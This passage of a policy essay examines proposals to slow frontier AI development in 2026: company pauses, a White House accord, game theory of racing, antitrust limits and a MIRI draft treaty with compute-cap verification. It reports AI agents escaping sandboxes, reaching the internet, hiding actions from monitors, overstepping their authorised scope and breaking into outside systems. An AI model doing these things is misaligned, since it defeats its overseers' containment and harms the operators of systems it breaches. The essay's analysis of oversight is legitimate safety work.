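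He thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous agents. Today's models can, so he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models.
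2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't require one. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later.

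Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right" but made no such promise. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding a model would protect people from its misuse but not from the danger that worries Amodei most, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

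Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. thezvi says the companies are doing some good by letting evaluators in, but aren't giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. That reason is understandable, but the restricted access limits what the evaluators can check. If they can't see how a company trains its models, they will find it hard to tell whether it has slowed down.

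### The White House accord

Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. They promised four layers of control: technical controls on each model, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest.

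The accord, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, covers training as well as deployment. The companies agreed to make sure their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This commitment would cover an unreleased model like the one behind most of the July breach, while several of the laws and bills on frontier AI would not.

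But the accord sets no limit on the pace of development. It also doesn't create a common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so each company can choose its own. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but a company that broke it would face no legal penalty. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law later.

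### What the companies stopped

The table lists the main halts to training, testing and release from August onwards.

| Company and date in 2026 | Trigger | What stopped | Duration | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face breach | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models, plus its largest planned training run of that kind | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | OpenAI's own account |
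| Anthropic, August | Breaches during its own tests | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Anthropic's own account |
| OpenAI, September | A research model got onto the internet | Training and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI's own account; METR and Redwood reviewed related safeguards |
| OpenAI, late September | GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its limits in internal tests | The planned October release of that model | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November | Press reports |
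| Anthropic, November | No incident; a higher internal standard | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A share prospectus also disclosed a delay |

OpenAI's August pause covered the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. Altman said the July security breach had forced the company to stop training and was the first he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The companies had no formal agreement to slow down, as Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, but to outsiders the whole industry seemed to be pausing in August.

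The September pause was broader. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, although OpenAI had spent much of the summer tightening its containment. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents broke out of sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to pass messages between supposedly isolated tasks. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

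The pause therefore did some good, but OpenAI alone decided when its defences were strong enough to resume. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes by 22 October, three weeks after training restarted.

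OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra looks more costly, because the company gave up a product it had planned to sell. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI deserves credit for acting on the result, but it was selling GPT-6.2 Astra within two months. The British government's published test of that model measured how well it hacks, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI corrected the fault.

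### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's latest delay is the only one in the table that wasn't prompted by an incident. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, so that staff could improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. If he isn't satisfied by then, Anthropic will wait longer. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees will follow. Smaller experiments continue, which will make up for part of the delay.

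Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. On 26 October, Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. This makes the announcement less newsworthy but more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. Outsiders still can't tell from the disclosure whether the time was used well.

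The effect on Anthropic's pace is modest. At the roughly doubled pace METR reported in November, the company could lose six full weeks of progress in a year and still make nearly 1.8 times as much progress as at its pace a year earlier. The actual loss is smaller because research hasn't stopped.

Anthropic also now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. This rule could matter more over time. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend that wait. Claude Fable 5.2 came out 69 days after Fable 5.1. At that rate, the longer wait could keep each new model out of capabilities research until its successor was nearly ready, whereas a 14-day wait leaves most of the time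 between releases for such research. Older models could continue this research under either rule.

Other companies have not followed. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI's Altman and Brockman answered Amodei's November essay within hours, but they instead proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Such limits would take effect only when systems were near or beyond human level, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

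### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic once had a much stronger commitment. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, it promised to pause development if a model's abilities outran the company's safeguards. It replaced that policy in February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

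The company's reason was that stopping alone could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses the advanced models it needs for safety research. This argument is reasonable, but it applies most strongly when the race is close, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners. According to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a promise that lapses whenever a rival is near gives little protection.

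Anthropic later said that it would slow down if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches dismissed as a pledge the company would never have to keep. The November delay is better than that pledge because it didn't depend on rivals slowing down too. But the delay was voluntary, and Anthropic is free to end it, just as it withdrew its promise in February.

### Why a company may race even if it would rather not

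Suppose two companies share a market worth $100 billion. If both slow down or both race, each gets half. If only one races, it gets $80 billion and the other gets $20 billion. Racing also makes accidents more likely, so each company that races adds $10 billion to its own expected losses and $10 billion to the other's. The table shows each company's expected result in billions of dollars, using these invented numbers.

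| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 10, B gets 70 |
| **A races** | A gets 70, B gets 10 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

Whatever company B does, company A does better by racing. It gets 70 instead of 50 if B slows down, and 30 instead of 10 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 30 each, although each would get 50 if both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios used in July for the companies' position.

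The example also helps explain why companies do sometimes stop alone. A company that races takes $30 billion of business from its rival. If it expects its own racing to cause accidents that would cost it more than $30 billion, it should slow down whatever the rival does. Most of the halts in 2026 followed an incident that embarrassed the company or exposed it to lawsuits, and ended once the company thought it had fixed the fault. Self-interest can produce that kind of pause, but it works much less well against a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

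Outside verification helps if companies respond to what it reveals. Suppose companies A and B agree to slow down for a year, but B secretly races, and A starts racing as soon as evaluators catch B. B earns at a rate of 70 a year until then and 30 a year afterwards. If the evaluators catch B after six months, it ends the year with 50, the same as if it had kept the agreement. B therefore gains from cheating only if detection takes longer than six months. Embedded evaluators could make such an agreement stable, but only if they can see training runs soon after the runs start and are free to report them.

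A legal duty works even when companies don't trust each other. In the example, a company always earns $20 billion more by racing than by slowing down, so the expected penalty has to exceed $20 billion. If regulators catch half of all violators, the fine must be above $40 billion. The fines of $1 million to $3 million in American state laws are far too small to change a company's choice. A power to halt an unlawful training run would do more, because it would remove the gain from racing.

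Real companies face several rivals, some in China, and can't reliably estimate the accident risk. Amodei nevertheless reaches a conclusion close to the one the example suggests. He argues that only a law can ensure widespread compliance, and that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He also wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime because legislation takes time, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

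### Could an agreement to slow down be illegal?

American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal regardless of their benefits, and judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. OpenAI and Anthropic could probably agree to share a method for detecting deceptive models without breaking the law. But if they agreed that neither would train a larger model before June, a customer could argue that they were restricting supply to keep prices high.

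*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a paper from November 2025, found real concern about antitrust law inside the companies. It quotes Anthropic's request for official guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation are lawful. An article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, says the problem is sharpest for a coordinated pause. Another Lawfare article proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

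Guidance of this kind would reassure companies about federal prosecution, but it wouldn't stop customers or competitors from suing. Congress could protect companies better by approving specific kinds of agreement, with a time limit and public reporting so that they couldn't use safety as an excuse to protect their profits. A compulsory waiting period would avoid most of the difficulty, because each company would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its rivals. Competition law doesn't stop a company from slowing down alone, as Anthropic did in November.

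### Does pacing remove the danger or postpone it?

Miotti of ControlAI objects that pacing does nothing about the threat of extinction. He argues that the companies would still be heading for superintelligence, only more slowly, and could reach it without knowing how to control it. Amodei replies that a slower pace gives developers time for the careful training and testing that he believes can make the risk very small.

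"Nothing" is too strong, because a delay could prevent the disaster if researchers used it to find a reliable method of control in time. But Miotti is right that a slower pace doesn't ensure this. A company could take twice as long and still not find one, and then somebody would have to stop it. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi can't find any explanation of how the company would discover this, or why it would then keep its word. Anthropic's decision in February to drop an earlier promise to pause makes that doubt more serious. Amodei's proposed regulator, which could block a training run, would address ControlAI's concern better than any voluntary delay, provided it refused permission when evidence of safety was missing.

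Some of Amodei's critics object less to the slowdown than to his role in it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition encourages recklessness, but doubts that the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suspects commercial motives. Anthropic has benefited from its reputation for caution, and its shares rose by about 7% on the day it announced the delay, although purchases by index funds may explain some of that rise. A slowdown that helps Anthropic's business could still reduce the risk, but the possible conflict of interest is a good reason for someone outside the company to verify it.

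Others think that no slowdown is needed. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei would give officials a kill switch with no plan for holding them accountable, and that the rules would favour companies with large legal teams. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* made a similar complaint before the September essay, with particular concern about restrictions on open models. These are good arguments for courts, fixed terms and exemptions for small developers. They don't show that developing AI at its present speed is safe, and following either argument would not have prevented the July breach.

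In September, Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to 12 months. If every American company stopped for six weeks while Chinese companies continued at the same pace, the United States would lose between 12% and 23% of that lead. Because Google and OpenAI have kept going, Anthropic's delay reduces that lead much less, but it also does little to slow frontier AI development.

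## An international ban and how it could be verified

A national ban leaves foreign developers free to continue, so ControlAI wants an international one that countries would "trust but verify", a Russian proverb Ronald Reagan liked to quote while negotiating nuclear cuts with the Soviet Union. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, has worked out what verification might involve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with notes on each article.

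They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The draft therefore puts the United States and China in charge of a coalition that tries to bring in every other country.

### What the draft would forbid

The draft bans superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test a system for that ability before it exists, so the working rules limit training compute instead.

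| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer submits code and data in advance; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

The MIRI draft's upper limit is the same as Miotti's 2023 cap, and about a twentieth of the computation that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Miotti would have let one international laboratory exceed his cap. The MIRI draft has no such laboratory, though it allows supervised exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

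People could keep using existing models, however large. A developer could also spend up to 10²³ FLOP on retraining one, which would allow corrections to dangerous behaviour. This approach is more sensible than the pause in Sanders and Casar's bill, which appears to forbid such corrections.

An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would coordinate the inspections and could change the compute limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous. Such a change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The restrictions might last for decades, compared with 20 years in ControlAI's plan. Possible conditions for lifting them include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agreement among experts that the methods work.

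Requiring approval from both China and the United States could let either country block the other's models out of commercial rivalry. China could block an American hospital's new model, for example. The technical body could treat safe uses as approved by default, but either government could veto that too.

### What inspectors could check

Verification would start with chips, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised ones and few factories can make them. The process would have four main steps:

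1. Inspectors track new chips from the factory. A country gives two weeks' notice before moving any, and a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.
2. Within 120 days, each country moves every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to a declared site. It registers the chips' location, type and serial numbers, and updates the register every 90 days.
3. Governments look for undeclared sites with satellites, electricity records, informers and spies.
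4. At declared sites, inspectors check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. For a training run that needs approval, they also check that the code uses only methods on an approved list.

ControlAI's earlier plan relied mainly on national regulators, which would license data centres with about 100 leading chips or more. The draft sets its limit at about a sixth of that and puts foreign inspectors inside the sites. Foreign inspectors are a better answer to distrust between countries, since the Chinese government would have little trust in an American regulator's assurances about American companies.

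These checks should work well against a very large project. Suppose a government secretly trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. It would need about 26,000 H100s running at half their peak speed. Including servers and cooling, the chips would draw roughly 36 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. The government could disguise the site as a factory, but it would also have to explain where the chips had gone.

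Inspectors could also ask to visit an undeclared site at short notice, which arms-control treaties call a challenge inspection. The draft's rules for these visits seem weak, because the Executive Council must approve them and acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. Even so, a refusal under the draft would arouse suspicion, and both countries could keep using their own intelligence services.

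### What inspectors could miss

A small project would be much harder to find. Running at half their peak speed, 64 H100s could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. They would cost about $2 million at 2025 prices and draw around 90 kilowatts, less than a typical American supermarket uses.

The owner could also put 16 chips in each of four buildings and train the model over the internet. The draft counts chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, and limits the memory at each unregistered site to make scattered training harder. But inspectors would have to discover that the sites were connected before they could enforce either rule.

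Informers are also more likely to expose large projects. If each person who knows about a project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project of 500 people has less than a 1% chance of staying secret for that year, while a project of 20 has about an 82% chance.

It is also hard to check what people do with existing models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Their draft mostly leaves the use of these models alone. But they warn that if someone has already trained a model that can automate much of AI research, governments will have to control its use as well as the training of new models.

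In November 2025, it was reasonable to leave that for later. A year on, Anthropic was using its models throughout its research, so an agreement signed now would probably need inspectors to examine what agents at declared sites were working on. They couldn't rely on the chips' activity alone, because in reinforcement learning, for example, a model spends much of its time producing answers, which can look very like ordinary use. Even with full access, OpenAI's staff took nine days to discover that their agents had attacked Hugging Face.

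### How better algorithms weaken a fixed cap

Like the limits in ControlAI's plan, a fixed cap weakens as training methods become more efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, a result that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ ÷ *r*ᵗ after *t* years. The table shows the effect of three rates of improvement. The last column assumes 16 H100s, the most anyone could keep unregistered, running at half their peak speed.

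| Efficiency gain a year | FLOP needed after three years | Drops below the ban (10²⁴) after | Drops below monitoring (10²²) after | Training time on 16 H100s after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ | Never | Never | 40 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²³ | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 18 months |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²² | 1.3 years | 3.9 years | 10 weeks |
| 16 times | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 10 months | 2.5 years | 4 days |

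At three or six times a year, a developer would still need approval after three years, so one that obeyed the law could not repeat the result without the inspectors knowing. At 16 times a year, developers would not have to tell the inspectors anything.

These dates depend on how much training compute it takes to make a model dangerous. No one has shown that a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP using today's methods would be dangerous, and companies have sold larger ones for years. If the danger started at 10²⁷ FLOP instead, the cap would last about four years longer at the slowest rate in the table, but less than two years longer at the fastest.

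Scher and colleagues take their figure of three times a year from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues. That study covered models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, though it could have been anywhere from five to 14 months. This is equivalent to a range of about 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. The rates of six and 16 are both above that range, and 16 is far above it.

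The true rate could still be higher now, because the study ended before developers began training models to reason at length and before AI did much of the research. Progress can also come in jumps. The Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, which is roughly two years' progress at the usual rate.

However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, found that much of the measured improvement in algorithms appears only in large training runs, and that progress for small models had been much slower. If so, someone hiding 16 chips would gain less than the table suggests. A cap would also slow research by ruling out large experiments.

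Even so, a limit on compute alone would probably work for only a few years. The technical body could keep lowering the limits, but this would soon become intrusive. If efficiency tripled every year, after three years the limit of 16 unregistered chips would have to fall to less than one chip to give the same protection. Governments would then have to monitor powerful home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

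### Restrictions on research

For this reason the draft also restricts research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade the inspectors. Governments would enforce this by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research.

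The verification scheme is weakest at detecting forbidden research. Chips can be tracked by serial number, but a researcher can work out a better training method on paper and tell nobody. The list of approved methods helps, because an unfamiliar method in an approved training run would be evidence of forbidden research, but it doesn't help detect a method that someone is saving for a secret run.

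AI also undermines the argument about the number of experts needed. If agents can do useful research, a government could run thousands of them at a declared site and need few human experts. Inspectors can't persuade an agent to become a whistleblower, though they could demand its records.

The restrictions would also stop some valuable work. A method that lets a model learn to read medical scans from fewer examples may also help a language model learn from less text. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that harmless AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work. A committee could approve methods one at a time, but it would need members who can recognize how a method could be used dangerously.

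Someone who rejects any limit on research should therefore expect a compute cap to work only temporarily. It could still be worth having if a few years were enough to make progress on alignment. But a ban meant to last 20 years needs either some control over research or a lot of luck in how slowly AI research advances.

### Responding to violations

A country that discovers a forbidden training run on its territory must stop and report it. Any project that breaks the limits without permission counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to prove what its owner intended.

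If a government is itself responsible, the others start with diplomacy and a procedure for settling disputes, then move to economic sanctions. Countries outside the agreement lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. As a last resort, members may disrupt a project by other means, and the draft requires every member at least not to obstruct such action.

These measures could work well against a small country that depends on imported chips. They are much less convincing against the two countries in charge, the United States and China. Neither could destroy a data centre in the other's territory without risking war between nuclear powers. Their compliance would depend mostly on whether each government believed that a superintelligence would endanger its own people, whoever built it. A government that expected to control its superintelligence would have a strong reason to cheat.

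### Would China take part?

Chinese leaders have publicly supported international rules on AI, but not a ban. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, President Xi Jinping urged China and the United States to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep people in charge of it. In September, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said Beijing wanted the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

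Xi also encourages countries to take advantage of open-source AI, which is hard to reconcile with a low cap on training. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese open model of late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly three times the draft's limit.

At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, prominent Chinese experts opposed the American companies' calls for a slowdown. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, put development above everything else but accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reporting. These experts don't set policy, but their views suggest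 that China would accept rules against particular dangerous systems more readily than a general cap.

China would gain something from a freeze, since its companies are behind the American ones and an agreement would stop that gap from growing. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their proposal. A Chinese leader might still refuse, because a freeze would leave American companies with the best existing models and prevent Chinese companies from training better ones.

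China might also sign and then cheat. Chip smuggling shows how much could escape the inspectors. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s in one place, they could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in under two days.

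However, smugglers have been evading rules that China opposes. If Beijing had agreed to a ban, Chinese police and customs officers would, in theory, be looking for the chips too. The smuggling is better evidence that governments have already lost track of many chips than that China would break an agreement it had joined. It also suggests that the 120-day deadline for registering every large cluster is optimistic.

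The supply of new chips is also changing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200s that Washington allows it to buy, because it is trying to build its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If China succeeds, inspectors will need access to Chinese factories and will no longer be able to rely on controlling a few foreign suppliers, which is a good argument for negotiating sooner.

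### The US and China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI, but not a ban. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 24 September that they had held their first dialogue on the subject during trade negotiations in the United States. Two days later, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they had agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

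The American government calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but it uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the name is not evidence that officials are discussing superintelligence in ControlAI's or MIRI's sense. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

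An incident channel between the US and China could be useful because AI agents can break into systems in other countries. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia has said an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal. If an American company's agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, China might mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. The US still has no federal law requiring this.

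As of mid-November, public statements didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese state media account 玉渊谭天 suggested that the next round should define a serious loss of control, set deadlines for reporting one and decide what happens to a side that fails to report. These would be sensible first steps towards verification, because governments that can't agree on what counts as an incident are unlikely to agree on what counts as a violation.

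UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round would take place on 27 November. It isn't clear whether it did.

Trump and Xi did reach one understanding in Shenzhen. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

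At the same summit, Trump said that the United States opposed and would not allow "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes his remarks at length. They plainly rule out the MIRI draft, but he might accept narrower agreements like the incident channel, since he also said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

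A ban would currently need a large change of policy in both China and the United States, so the objection that China would never agree leaves out the United States. China hasn't offered to stop, and the American president has refused to let anyone make his country stop. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, but The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes continuing disputes over chips.

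### How far nuclear arms control is a guide

Rival countries have accepted intrusive inspections to control nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START I treaty in 1991. It took effect in 1994, and inspectors made hundreds of site visits in the first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues point out that such precedents show only that countries can agree to these measures, not that the same measures would stop a superintelligence.

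The record on compliance is less reassuring. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined, withdrew and tested a bomb. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Verification had helped the United States identify the problem, but Russia didn't give up the disputed missile, so the United States withdrew from the treaty five years later.

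The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been quite successful at keeping the number of nuclear states low. A ban on superintelligence would have to meet a much higher standard if, as its supporters believe, a single violation could kill everyone.

Chips are also harder to control than nuclear material in some respects. Uranium and plutonium give off radiation, and a country needs large plants to make enough of either for a bomb. The same chips can run a legal chatbot and train an illegal model on the same day, and someone can copy a finished model onto a few disks. But only a handful of companies can make leading AI chips, which gives inspectors a better starting point than they had with uranium.

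Governments could take a long time to agree on measurement. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty didn't enter into force until 1990, after they had settled how to measure the explosions. AI changes too quickly for a delay of 16 years. Scher and colleagues propose building up their agreement in stages, starting with measures to increase transparency and confidence. That approach makes sense even if you doubt that governments will ever accept the full ban.

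### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which no major power would let a rival gain overwhelming superiority through AI. If China saw an American project approaching that point, it could damage the project with a cyberattack or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centre. Since the United States could do the same to China, both would have a reason to hold back.

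This approach doesn't require anyone to sign an agreement or admit foreign inspectors, and both countries already have the spies and hackers it needs. It could also make an agreement more likely, because a government that expects sabotage may prefer inspections.

MIRI's *Summary* of its research on responses to advanced AI objects that a government would have to recognise a dangerous project in time and be able to stop it, which is difficult if the government doesn't know what the project's models can do. The *Summary* also warns that sabotage could start a war, and that countries that had given up on military superiority might still build very capable systems to make money, and lose control of them.

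The first objection applies to a treaty as well. A government trying to deter a rival has to find the same hidden chips and secret algorithms as a treaty inspector would, but with less information, because the rival has declared nothing. Each side also has a reason to hide its data centres or bury them underground, so deterrence may make detection harder over time.

The danger of a mistake is also greater, because if both countries expected sabotage, an accident like the July breach could look like the first strike. The incident channel would reduce this risk if the side receiving the call believed the caller.

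A ban could still allow sabotage, since the MIRI draft lets members disrupt a project if everything else fails. It would also have chips grouped at declared sites, partly so that others could disable them quickly. But a government would usually have inspection reports and a chance to settle the dispute before deciding to act, which makes an agreement the better option if the two countries can reach one. Until they do, the threat of sabotage may exist whether or not anyone adopts it as a strategy.
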